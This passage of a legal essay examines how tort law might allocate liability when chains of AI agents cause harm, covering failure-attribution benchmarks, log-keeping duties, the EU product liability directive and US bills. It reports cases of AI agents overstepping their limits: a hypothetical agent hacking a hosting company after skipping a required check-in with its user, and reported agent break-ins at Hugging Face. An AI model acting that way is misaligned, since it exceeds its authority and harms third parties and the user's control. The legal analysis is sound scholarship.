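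In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court dealt with a much larger group, the roughly 200 companies that had made the drug DES to the same formula. Judith Sindell alleged that DES her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her cancer, but decades later she could not find out which company had made the pills. The court let her sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A company with 30 percent of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1,000,000 award.

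Market share liability depends on the products being interchangeable and equally dangerous, so that over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. AI agents rarely meet that condition. Two firms may rent the same model but give it different tools, instructions and limits, which can make one agent far more dangerous than the other. How a court would define the market is also unclear, and measuring it by sales, users or messages could give each firm a quite different share. If the fault is in the shared model, the plaintiff already knows who made it and does not need market share liability to identify a defendant.

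The rule would work better for simple shared parts. Suppose five firms had copied the same faulty code into connectors that confuse pounds with kilograms, and the hospital could not tell which firm's connector had handled the child's record. The five connectors would be interchangeable for the rule's purposes because they share the same defect. But many states have refused to follow *Sindell*, and courts that accept it have rarely applied it far beyond DES cases.

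### Treating the chain as one unit

Some reformers would let the victim treat the whole chain as a single defendant. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission on liability and new technologies proposed a rule for firms that cooperate to provide a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can prove that at least one element caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but cannot prove which one, every firm that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable. To decide whether there is a unit, a court would consider whether the firms marketed their products together, how much the products depend on each other, and how specific the combination is.

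The group gives the example of a smart alarm made by one company, added to a smart home system made by another, installed by a third, and running on a fourth company's software. A burglar breaks in and the alarm fails to alert the police. The owner should not have to study the contracts among the four companies to find out whom to sue.

Firms A, B and C in the overdose case would probably form such a unit if they had agreed to connect their systems. The two booksellers would not, because they were competitors and had no agreement. The rule still requires a fault or defect somewhere in the unit, so it helps a victim who can't identify the faulty part but not one hurt by parts that all worked properly.

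In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose vicarious liability for an agent that acts for a particular person or firm. They would make businesses liable for harm from close cooperation between people and machines. Their third regime covers only algorithms so interconnected that nobody can isolate one program's contribution. In those cases, a fund paid for by the industry would compensate the victim without a court having to find a wrongdoer.

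The fund is the only proposal that clearly covers the flash crash. Its main difficulty is deciding who pays into it. The programs that trade on one exchange belong to a recognisable industry, but harm from a hospital's network may come from medical software, maintenance agents and a cloud provider, whose owners have little in common except that their programs interacted.

IMDA's paper describes options between these two. More than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, discussed what should happen if an agent harms strangers. In their example, a user, Alice, tells her agent to book a popular class at midnight and to ask before doing anything sensitive. The document with her details is offline for maintenance, so the agent hacks the company that hosts it. This causes the company losses and exposes other customers' data. The agent's recorded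 reasoning shows that it considered asking Alice but assumed she was asleep.

Everyone in the example may have taken reasonable care. The group therefore considered joint and several strict liability for a defined set of firms, such as the model's developer, the firm that built the agent and the deployer. Alternatively, the law could require one firm to pay first, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the events, and let it recover from the others. The paper makes no recommendation.

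### Careful firms that pay for careless ones

The most serious objection is that these schemes could treat a firm that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that didn't. Some members of the Singapore group feared that this would discourage careful work, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose better monitoring would cost a firm $50,000 a year and prevent $200,000 of expected harm. A firm that has to pay for the harm its own carelessness causes will buy the monitoring. If ten firms share every loss equally, the monitoring would save the firm only $20,000, so it won't buy it.

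Schroeder de Witt and colleagues see the same problem in the security of agent networks, even without shared liability. A firm that invests in security bears the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to others. Equal contributions to a fund would therefore leave these weak incentives in place.

Other members of the Singapore group replied that a firm should not escape liability just because it was careful, since it released its agent knowing that agents are unpredictable. This is a good reason to make the firm help pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, but not to make it pay for a partner's carelessness, which has nothing to do with the unpredictability of agents.

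A better reply is that contribution claims can make the careless firm pay in the end, provided it has the money. The difficult technical dispute still takes place, but the victim no longer has to wait for it. A fund could achieve something similar by charging more to firms with poor safety records, as car insurers do with drivers.

A fair division of liability has to consider fault as well as causal contribution. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts could divide liability among an agent system's providers according to their contribution to the harm. One measure of contribution that researchers use is the Shapley value, which averages the difference each participant makes across every possible order of adding them. Whichever hospital agent is added first causes no harm, and the other then accounts for all of it, so each gets half. The split would be the same even if one firm had refused to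 test its agent alongside others and the other firm had urged it to.

Firms in a pipeline can also protect themselves. Before connecting to firm B's agent, firm A can require B to set a dose limit or carry insurance. Shared liability gives A a reason to insist on these terms, and A is much better placed to do so than the patient. Such precautions matter because one insecure tool can compromise every agent that connects to it, and the tool's owner may be a volunteer who could never pay a judgment. If somebody has to bear the volunteer's share, it seems fairer to choose the firm that decided to use the tool than the person it injured.

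That argument is much weaker for programs that meet by chance. A bookseller can't inspect its rival's pricing rule, and a pension fund can't choose who else trades on the exchange. The limits that the Singapore group discussed seem necessary here: a cap on the amount, a restriction to high-risk or consumer uses, or a cut-off after one or two links in the chain. If a court counted links from Alice's agent, a one-link limit might let the hosting company recover but exclude the customers whose data was exposed. Such a limit would make liability more predictable for the firms, but it could deny compensation to the people who had the least control over any of the programs.

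## Proving which link failed

The hospital example has so far assumed that firm C's connector misread the child's weight. A real family would start with only an injured child and a wrong dose, and would have to work out the rest from records that several firms hold. Engineers have much the same problem when a team of agents makes a mistake and they want to know which part to repair. They call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been measuring how well software can do it.

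### From the first benchmark to the best results of 2026

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions published Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure, in 2025. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. People designed the teams in 58 runs, and a program assembled them in the other 126. Experts read each log and agreed, over several rounds, on which agent was responsible and which step was decisive.

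The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. That is a but-for test with an extra rule for choosing among several but-for causes, and tort law has no such rule. In the overdose case, the decisive step would be the connector's misreading, not the pharmacist's approval, although a court could hold both C and the hospital liable.

Software was bad at finding the failed link at first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports early scores of 51 to 54 percent for identifying the right agent and about 13 percent for identifying the right step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the program-assembled runs, a model that simply read the whole log found the right step 15.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would have found it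 19.1 percent of the time.

The best methods now identify the right agent about 70 percent of the time and the right step nearly half the time. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces how information passed between agents, then shows a model the steps that fed into the final answer in detail and only an outline of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method scored 69.6 percent for the agent and 46.2 percent for the step on Who&When. The model also received the correct answers to the tasks, but people in a real case could have that information too. The family of an overdosed child, for example, would know the correct dose. Liao and colleagues did about as well without the answers, with results that work out at 69 percent for the agent and 45 percent for the step across both kinds of run.

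Most of those runs are short, but *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 ordinary failures that averaged 156 steps, and the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. The paper's best method found the exact step in 24.1 percent of cases and the responsible role in 51.1 percent. Always naming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would have found the right role in 40.3 percent.

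People find this hard as well. When two annotators labelled the same failure for that benchmark, they agreed on the role 66.1 percent of the time and on the step 40.3 percent. In more than a third of the pairs, the steps they chose were over 20 apart. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 289 logs, experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, and another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

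Benchmarks also differ in how they define the agent at fault. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues blame that agent, not the one that made the mistake. Under their definition, the pharmacist would be to blame for the overdose. So a low score can mean that a failure has no single right answer. This is less of a problem in court, because a court can find that a harm had several causes.

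Software does better with broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) examines only whether a failed coding run was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a model that could run the code scored 0.833 with human annotators, who scored 0.929 with one another. Weaker models tended to attribute too many failures to the task, a bias that would favor a developer in court.

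### Running the pipeline again

An expert can test a suspected cause more directly by rerunning the pipeline with one thing changed. If the expert corrects only the child's weight and the dose comes out at 300 milligrams, that is strong evidence that the misreading was a but-for cause.

Some researchers build their test cases this way. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 12,326 failures by replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, planting one error there, and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes a planted error only if it turned a success into a failure. *AgenTracer* (2026) also uses replays and planted faults to label failed runs. By contrast, Liao and colleagues' "counterfactual verification" uses a model to predict what would have happened, without rerunning anything.

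Replaying real failures has helped only a little so far. When Chen and colleagues let their tool rerun the system to test possible causes, its accuracy at identifying the step that failed rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

Random variation between runs is one difficulty. An agent that normally succeeds 80 percent of the time will fail on about one run in five even if the planted error is harmless. A single failure after a change therefore proves little unless the experimenter also reruns the unchanged version several times.

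With enough reruns, an expert can still support the plaintiff's case. Suppose the expert reruns the hospital's pipeline 100 times as it was, and 60 runs end in an overdose. With the weight corrected, 20 out of 100 do. The correction would have prevented at least 40 of the original 60 overdoses, or 67 percent, because at most 20 would still have happened. If the reruns accurately reproduce what happened that day, the misreading was more likely than not a but-for cause. But if 35 of the corrected runs end in an overdose, the correction would have prevented at least 25 of the 60, or 42 percent. The true share could be higher, because some of the 35 might be runs that would have gone well without the correction, but the reruns alone cannot show whether it is.

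The expert also has to change the right thing. Replacing firm B's answer of 660 milligrams with 300 keeps the child safe, but it does not test any carelessness on B's part. To test that, the expert has to add the missing check of weight against age and see whether the order stops, although the expert can rerun only the AI agents and not the pharmacist.

A faithful replay may be impossible by the time of trial. A developer may have retired the model, websites may have changed, and a firm in the middle of the chain may refuse access to its agent. A court can order a party to preserve evidence, but the family would have to know early which model versions to ask for.

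### The civil standard of proof

In an American negligence case, the plaintiff normally has to prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. A tool's accuracy score, whether 70 percent for identifying the agent that failed or 46 percent for identifying the step, doesn't establish whether its finding in a particular case meets this standard. The scores are averages over test cases, and the case in court may be much easier or harder.

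Courts are also reluctant to let a plaintiff win on general statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked one at night, and she could not identify the bus. The defendant was the only company with a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough to take the case to a jury. A family would be in a similar position if its only evidence was that a tool had identified B's agent as the one at fault, and that the tool identifies the right agent 70 percent of the time.

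Even a very high score may not measure any skill at tracing causes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined one group of runs from Who&When Pro in which planting the error also cut off the agent's written reasoning right after the faulty step. Models trained on those runs learned to rely on this and scored at least 99.7 percent, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

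A federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence can consider the known error rate of the expert's method. A lawyer could truthfully say that a tool for finding the failed link has an error rate of 0.3 percent, even though it might fail on the log in question. The judge should ask how the tool performed on logs that came from the same kind of pipeline and had no planted errors.

The tools are more useful for deciding where to look. A tool that narrows 156 steps to five saves an expert a lot of reading, even if its first choice is usually wrong. The expert can then check those five against the original records, and the jury can rely on the records without hearing about the tool's score.

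### Seven handoffs at 90 percent

Suppose a task passed through seven handoffs, and an expert reconstructs each one correctly 90 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole account is right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent, so the account is slightly more likely than not to contain a mistake. If the mistakes tend to occur together, perhaps because one faulty clock made every timestamp wrong, that chance is higher, though never above 90 percent.

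The family does not have to prove the whole story, although the defendants will want the jury to think about the 48 percent. To win against C, it has to show that C carelessly let its connector turn 66 pounds into 66 kilograms and that the child received a dose based on that weight. The hospital's own record gives 66 pounds, but an order for 660 milligrams at ten milligrams per kilogram shows that something used a weight of 66 kilograms. If only the connector carried the weight from the record to the order, the family can leave the rest of the chain unexplained, and a mistake about another handoff would not hurt its case against C.

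It also matters less which link failed if one firm owns several of them, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in. But if two firms are equally likely to have made the error, the family may need a rule like the one applied to the two careless hunters in *Summers v. Tice*.

Courts usually ask a jury to decide each element separately, which also helps plaintiffs. If carelessness and causation are independent and each 70 percent likely, the plaintiff has proved both, even though the chance that both are true is only 49 percent.

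In some cases a plaintiff can win without identifying the failure. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say who had hurt him. The California Supreme Court let him use the doctrine against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, and left it to them to explain what had happened. The child's family is in much the same position, since only the firms and the hospital can see inside the pipeline. But the doctrine applies only if careful firms seldom have such accidents, and agents sometimes make mistakes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A confusion between pounds and kilograms fits the doctrine better than an unexplained decision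 by a language model. It is also uncertain how many courts would extend *Ybarra* from one operating room to several unrelated companies.

### How ordinary people pick a cause

Even with perfect records, jurors would have to decide which causes mattered. Carro and Lagnado's study of causal judgments gives some idea of how they might do it. Across five experiments, 689 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through an online research panel, each read one version of a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts for its user. They rated everyone involved, including the AI, from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

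That last question is the but-for test in everyday language. In the basic version, where the user asked only for money, participants rated the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. So on average they thought the user's request was probably necessary, yet they rated the user at only 42 as a cause. They seem to have distinguished being necessary from being *the* cause, much as the law distinguishes factual cause from proximate cause.

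Once the AI had chosen the method, letting it choose the goal too made almost no difference to the ratings. Whether a person or an AI filled each role mattered much more. When an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack, participants rated the person's causality at 93 and the AI's at 27. When one told the other to hack, participants rated the person as the greater cause whether the person gave the order or carried it out.

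Participants rated a developer that had ignored alarming test results about the same as one that had run no tests. The law treats the two differently, since ignoring a known danger can justify punitive damages. When the story split the AI into a planning model and a tool that acted, the tool scored 78 and the model 69. A company that supplies only the model might therefore benefit from being one step further from the harm.

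The results suggest that jurors in a trial over the overdose may judge the pharmacist more harshly than an agent that made an equally bad mistake. A plaintiff who wants to hold the firms liable should therefore focus on what people at those firms decided, and say as little as possible about what the software "chose".

The study cannot show how jurors would deal with a missing or disputed log, because participants knew exactly who had done what. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of fault, and a score of 42 does not mean that participants would have made the user pay 42 percent. Every version of the story involved a deliberate theft, which may prompt different intuitions from a careless dosing error.

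### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a companion to the article on fluid agency, proposes a way for courts to trace responsibility back to people. A court would examine an AI system as if it had a state of mind, but only to find out what the people behind it had chosen. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility.

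In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates a group of ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, and the user's request was innocent. The three stand-ins direct attention to the people who decided what CreatorBot should pursue, what it could predict about the copying, and what limits applied to the bots it created.

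The question about safeguards is the most useful of the three. It is very close to ordinary negligence, because asking whether B's agent had a check of weight against age amounts to asking whether B took reasonable care. The stand-in for foresight is riskier. If the agent's log contained the words "possible overdose", that would show that the system had the information and that B could have built in a warning, but not that anyone at B knew of the danger. A court that inferred the firm's knowledge too quickly from the agent's prediction could punish the firm for something nobody there had seen.

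The graph is a good way to present a complicated case to a jury, but it supplies no evidence. Unless somebody recorded what passed between the agents, the arrows are guesses. Yao's four questions about the interaction log also depend on those records.

### A duty to record each handoff

In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should require those records before serious harm occurs. When agents choose one another, a deployer may not know which of them worked on its behalf. She wants every handoff to leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that leads back to its developer, because even a complete log of an agent's actions is not much use if nobody can find the agent's owner.

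Some of the technology exists. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, an open project that has published standard ways to record agents' actions and tool calls, and to work by the US standards agency NIST on identifying agents. She thinks the missing part is a legal duty to use such tools.

She overstates the problem when she writes that without these records a plaintiff faces a "near-impossible task". The family in the overdose case could establish much of what happened from the order and the hospital's own record. But the experiments support her view of what a log should contain. When Chen and colleagues hid the system's configuration and the inputs each agent had received, leaving only the outputs, their tool's accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent in identifying the agent at fault and from 30 to 17 percent in identifying the step. A log of outputs would show that B's agent recommended 660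 milligrams, but might not show what weight it had been given.

A duty to keep logs would need its own penalty, because an ordinary negligence claim over a missing log would usually fail. Failing to keep a log is rarely a but-for cause of an injury, since the child would have received the same overdose with or without a record of it. The claim could succeed if someone would have been watching the log and stepped in.

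### When the log is missing

Courts already have a partial remedy for lost evidence, called an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this remedy for electronic records. The rule applies when a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the records can't be restored or replaced. The judge may then tell the jury to draw the inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the loss was careless, the judge can order milder measures to make up for the harm to the other side. Some state courts, including New York's, allow an adverse inference even for careless loss.

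The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. If firm B deletes its log a week after the hospital reports the injury, it has breached that duty. It probably has not if its system erases every log after 24 hours and nobody noticed the overdose until the third day. The duty also does not cover a firm that never recorded anything, because that firm had no records to preserve. Yao's proposed inference from a missing log would close that gap.

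A court should draw the inference only against the party responsible for the gap. C's missing log is no reason to assume the worst about B. A court also should not blame a firm for records that an intruder destroyed, as the attackers reportedly did at Binance, unless the firm carelessly left its only copy where the intruder could reach it.

An adverse inference about one handoff also does not prove the rest of the claim. Even if the jury infers that B's agent received the child's age, the family still has to persuade the jury that a careful firm would have compared the age with the weight.

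### Cost, privacy and who holds the records

The cost of keeping records is a weak objection for large firms. In tests by Luo and colleagues, reading a complete record from the long benchmark took about 53,000 tokens, very roughly 200 kilobytes of text. A hospital that handled 1,000 such tasks a day would produce about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Recording the full input to every step would multiply this, though much of it would be repetition that compresses well. The main expense is storing the records securely for years. A hospital can afford that, but a volunteer who wrote a free connector may not be able to, and a strict duty to keep records could drive such people away.

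Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the overdose would contain the child's weight, illness and medicines, and under a simple rule every firm in the chain would keep a copy. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, employees alleged that thieves had stolen their personal data from their employer's computers and used it to file false tax returns. To reduce the risk of theft, the child's hospital could keep the only full log, while each firm kept a digital fingerprint of every message it sent or received. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the message, so it would expose tampering without revealing the child's details. But the fingerprints could not replace the text if the hospital lost it, and the hospital would itself be a likely defendant.

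The hardest objection to answer is that firms control their own records. Until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, an injured person often sees only what the system produced, and the attribution tools did worst when they had only that output. Firms also decide what to record and how long to keep it, so the records a judge would order them to hand over may not exist. They may withhold the records they do have as trade secrets, though a judge can limit who sees those.

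Unless the law requires firms to keep logs, they have an incentive to record less. Tesla's record of 23 strikeouts became some of the best evidence against it, and a company that had not counted them would have faced less evidence. Requiring every firm in the chain to keep logs would remove the advantage of recording less, provided someone outside each firm could check that its log was complete.

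## Laws and bills that change the causal test

A legislature can make the family's case easier by changing what the family has to prove. It can let a court presume a defect or a cause that the family can't prove, or it can make a firm pay for the harm its agent does, however careful the firm was. The European Union has passed a law that does some of both. Members of the US Congress have proposed several such laws, but none has passed.

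### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) holds manufacturers strictly liable. It replaces a product liability law from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, while American courts have left open whether it is one. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention AI systems and include software that customers only reach over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use in a European court.

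Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column on home remedies mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Firm B, which supplied the dosing agent in the hospital example, might argue that "660 milligrams" is also only information. That argument looks weak because B's software calculated the figure for one child, whereas the recitals exclude things like e-books and media files.

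Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how other products are likely to affect it and whether it can keep learning after its release. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Abungu argues for much the same rule in American law.

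A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This raises the level-of-generality problem again, because the outcome can depend on how broadly the defect is described. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that B's agent skipped a check on one strange combination of inputs, but a competent tester would have discovered that the agent sometimes accepts absurd weights. Member states can keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product.

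### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but now has more help. Under article 9, someone who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the defendant may have to compile new documents from its data. This matters most in the many European countries where plaintiffs normally get little of the defendant's evidence before trial.

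If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. Unlike a party seeking an adverse inference in an American federal court, the claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant meant to hide anything. But article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a firm that never kept a log has no log to disclose. The recitals partly close that gap. If another law required the product to record its operation and it could not, the court presumes a defect.

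Article 10 contains two presumptions about causation. If the claimant proves a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A family relying on the second presumption does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

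The second rule is less generous than it looks to an American, because national courts in Europe often require a high degree of probability, according to the recitals. Lowering the standard to "likely" may only put a European family in roughly the same position as an American one. In the earlier example, one set of results from rerunning the hospital's pipeline showed that the correct weight would have prevented at least 42 percent of the overdoses. An American plaintiff with no better evidence should lose, but a European court would have to decide whether 42 percent is "likely", a word the directive does not define.

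### The overdose in a European court

Suppose the overdose happened in Lyon, to a child whose records came from an American clinic and gave her weight in pounds. All the firms released their software after 9 December.

Firm C's connector is software, so it is a product even though it contains no AI. Once the family proves that the connector confuses pounds with kilograms, the court will presume that it caused the overdose, because that defect would be expected to cause a wrong dose. C could rebut the presumption by showing that the weight reached the dosing agent another way.

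Firm A sold the prescription system, and is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The family can therefore sue A over C's mistake without finding any fault in A's own software. The position is less clear if A's agent found B's agent in a marketplace and connected to it on its own. Under the recitals, a manufacturer has not consented to a connection merely because it made the connection technically possible. A would rely on that sentence, and the family would reply that A's own product went further and made the connection.

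B's liability again depends on what its agent received. A dosing agent that receives a child's age but accepts an adult's weight probably falls short of the safety people expect, especially since B could foresee that other software would sometimes send it bad data. If A had designed the system so that B's agent received only the weight, B could use a defence for component makers whose part was defective only because of the larger product's design or its manufacturer's instructions.

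The hospital is not a manufacturer unless it built or substantially modified the system, so the family would sue it under French law on hospitals. The pharmacist's careless click doesn't reduce what the family can collect from the firms, because under article 13 a manufacturer stays fully liable when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. So if B's product was defective because a stranger could tamper with the dose through a planted instruction, the stranger's act would not reduce B's liability either. A defendant could still argue that the defect played no part in the damage.

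Every liable firm is jointly and severally liable. With the percentages and $1,000,000 award from the earlier example, the family could collect the full amount from C, which had 15 percent of the fault. C would then have to recover what it could from the others under national law.

There is an exception if C is a small software company and A agreed in their contract not to pursue it: A cannot recover C's share. A would then bear $500,000 instead of $350,000, assuming the hospital and B paid their parts. If a volunteer had written the connector for free, outside any business, the directive would not apply to the volunteer, but A would still be liable for having built the connector into a commercial product. This seems a good way to handle harm caused by a volunteer who could never pay a judgment.

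### Excluded losses and national adoption

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves support a claim.

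Most victims of the incidents that led to the American bills would therefore get nothing from the directive. Hugging Face is a company. Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online, mainly suffered damage to his reputation. An ordinary customer whose savings an agent transferred to a fraudster would have lost only money. They would all have to rely on other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

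Each member state must have national legislation implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. If France missed the deadline, the family generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private firm. A French court would have to interpret existing French law to fit the directive as far as possible, and the family might be able to claim compensation from the state. The 1985 law still applies to older products, so a lawyer would also have to check when each firm released its product. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it changes the product substantially.

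The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and decided in 2025 to withdraw it. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies and claims against firms that merely used an AI system. A claimant who proved that the defendant had been careless, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, could have asked the court to presume that the carelessness had influenced the output. That presumption would have helped with the hardest step in many of these cases, but probably not in the overdose case. A recital excluded harm that occurred when a person considered an AI's advice and then acted on it, and the pharmacist's approval might have been enough to trigger that exclusion.

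### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal version of product liability for AI (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last of these is clearly strict liability.

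The bill keeps proximate cause in all these claims. The defect or carelessness must be "a proximate cause" of the harm, so the harm can have other proximate causes. But a deployer that deliberately misuses an AI system is liable only if the misuse is "*the* proximate cause". Michigan's Supreme Court once interpreted that phrase in a state law to mean the single most immediate and direct cause. If federal courts did the same, a deployer could misuse an agent and avoid liability under this part of the bill because the agent's own act came later. The sponsors may not have intended any difference, and could remove it by changing "the" to "a".

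The bill would do more to help with proof. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm, even without knowing which defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from something else. This inference resembles *res ipsa loquitur* and has the same limits.

The bill's definition of harm is much wider than the European one and includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Shambaugh's injury would qualify, though he would still have to find a developer whose defective product or carelessness caused it. Whether Hugging Face could sue is less clear. The bill's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals. The US Supreme Court has read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being.

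The bill's treatment of deployers would change the result of the overdose case if firm A is insolvent. The hospital would owe whatever A would have owed, so the family would not lose A's $350,000. The hospital could in theory recover the money from A, but A has none. If A is solvent and in court, and the hospital has neither modified nor misused the system, the judge must dismiss the hospital from the claim brought under the bill, though a state-law claim over the pharmacist would presumably survive.

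The rule for cases where both the developer and the deployer are at fault needs redrafting. It would make them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which mixes joint and several liability with several liability. A court would have to guess which to apply, and a wrong guess could cost the victim most of the award.

The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers would object that they could not have priced or insured a liability that did not yet exist. The bill has made little visible progress, and in May 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as introduced.

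### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the Senate hearing

In response to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and later hacking by AI agents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that this law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own.

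*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main terms of the US Senate bill on AI agent liability. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

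The bill would change the mental element more than the causal one. In its suit under California's hacking law, LASST has to show that OpenAI knew about the access itself. Under the bill, it would be enough that OpenAI knew its agents *could* hack, which was the ability it was testing. The dispute would then be about precautions. A plaintiff would presumably still have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI could still argue that some of the hundreds of attacking agents would have got through anyway.

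The knowledge requirement would exclude few developers, since any developer of a leading model should know that it can hack. Liability would then depend mainly on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. That is very close to ordinary negligence, with prison as a possible penalty. This standard seems acceptable for a civil claim, but criminal law usually requires something worse than carelessness.

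Hawley promoted the plan at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026. If a recklessly made agent shuts down a bank or crashes an emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as introduced, but a day later *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) still described it as planned.

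### Liability without carelessness

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

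The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The rule would clearly apply if an agent broke into a company to finish an innocent task. But if a criminal told the agent to break in, the developer would argue that the rule does not apply because the criminal intended the act.

A third proposal comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for legislators to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, strictly liable for catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove a defect. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant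 disruption to critical infrastructure.

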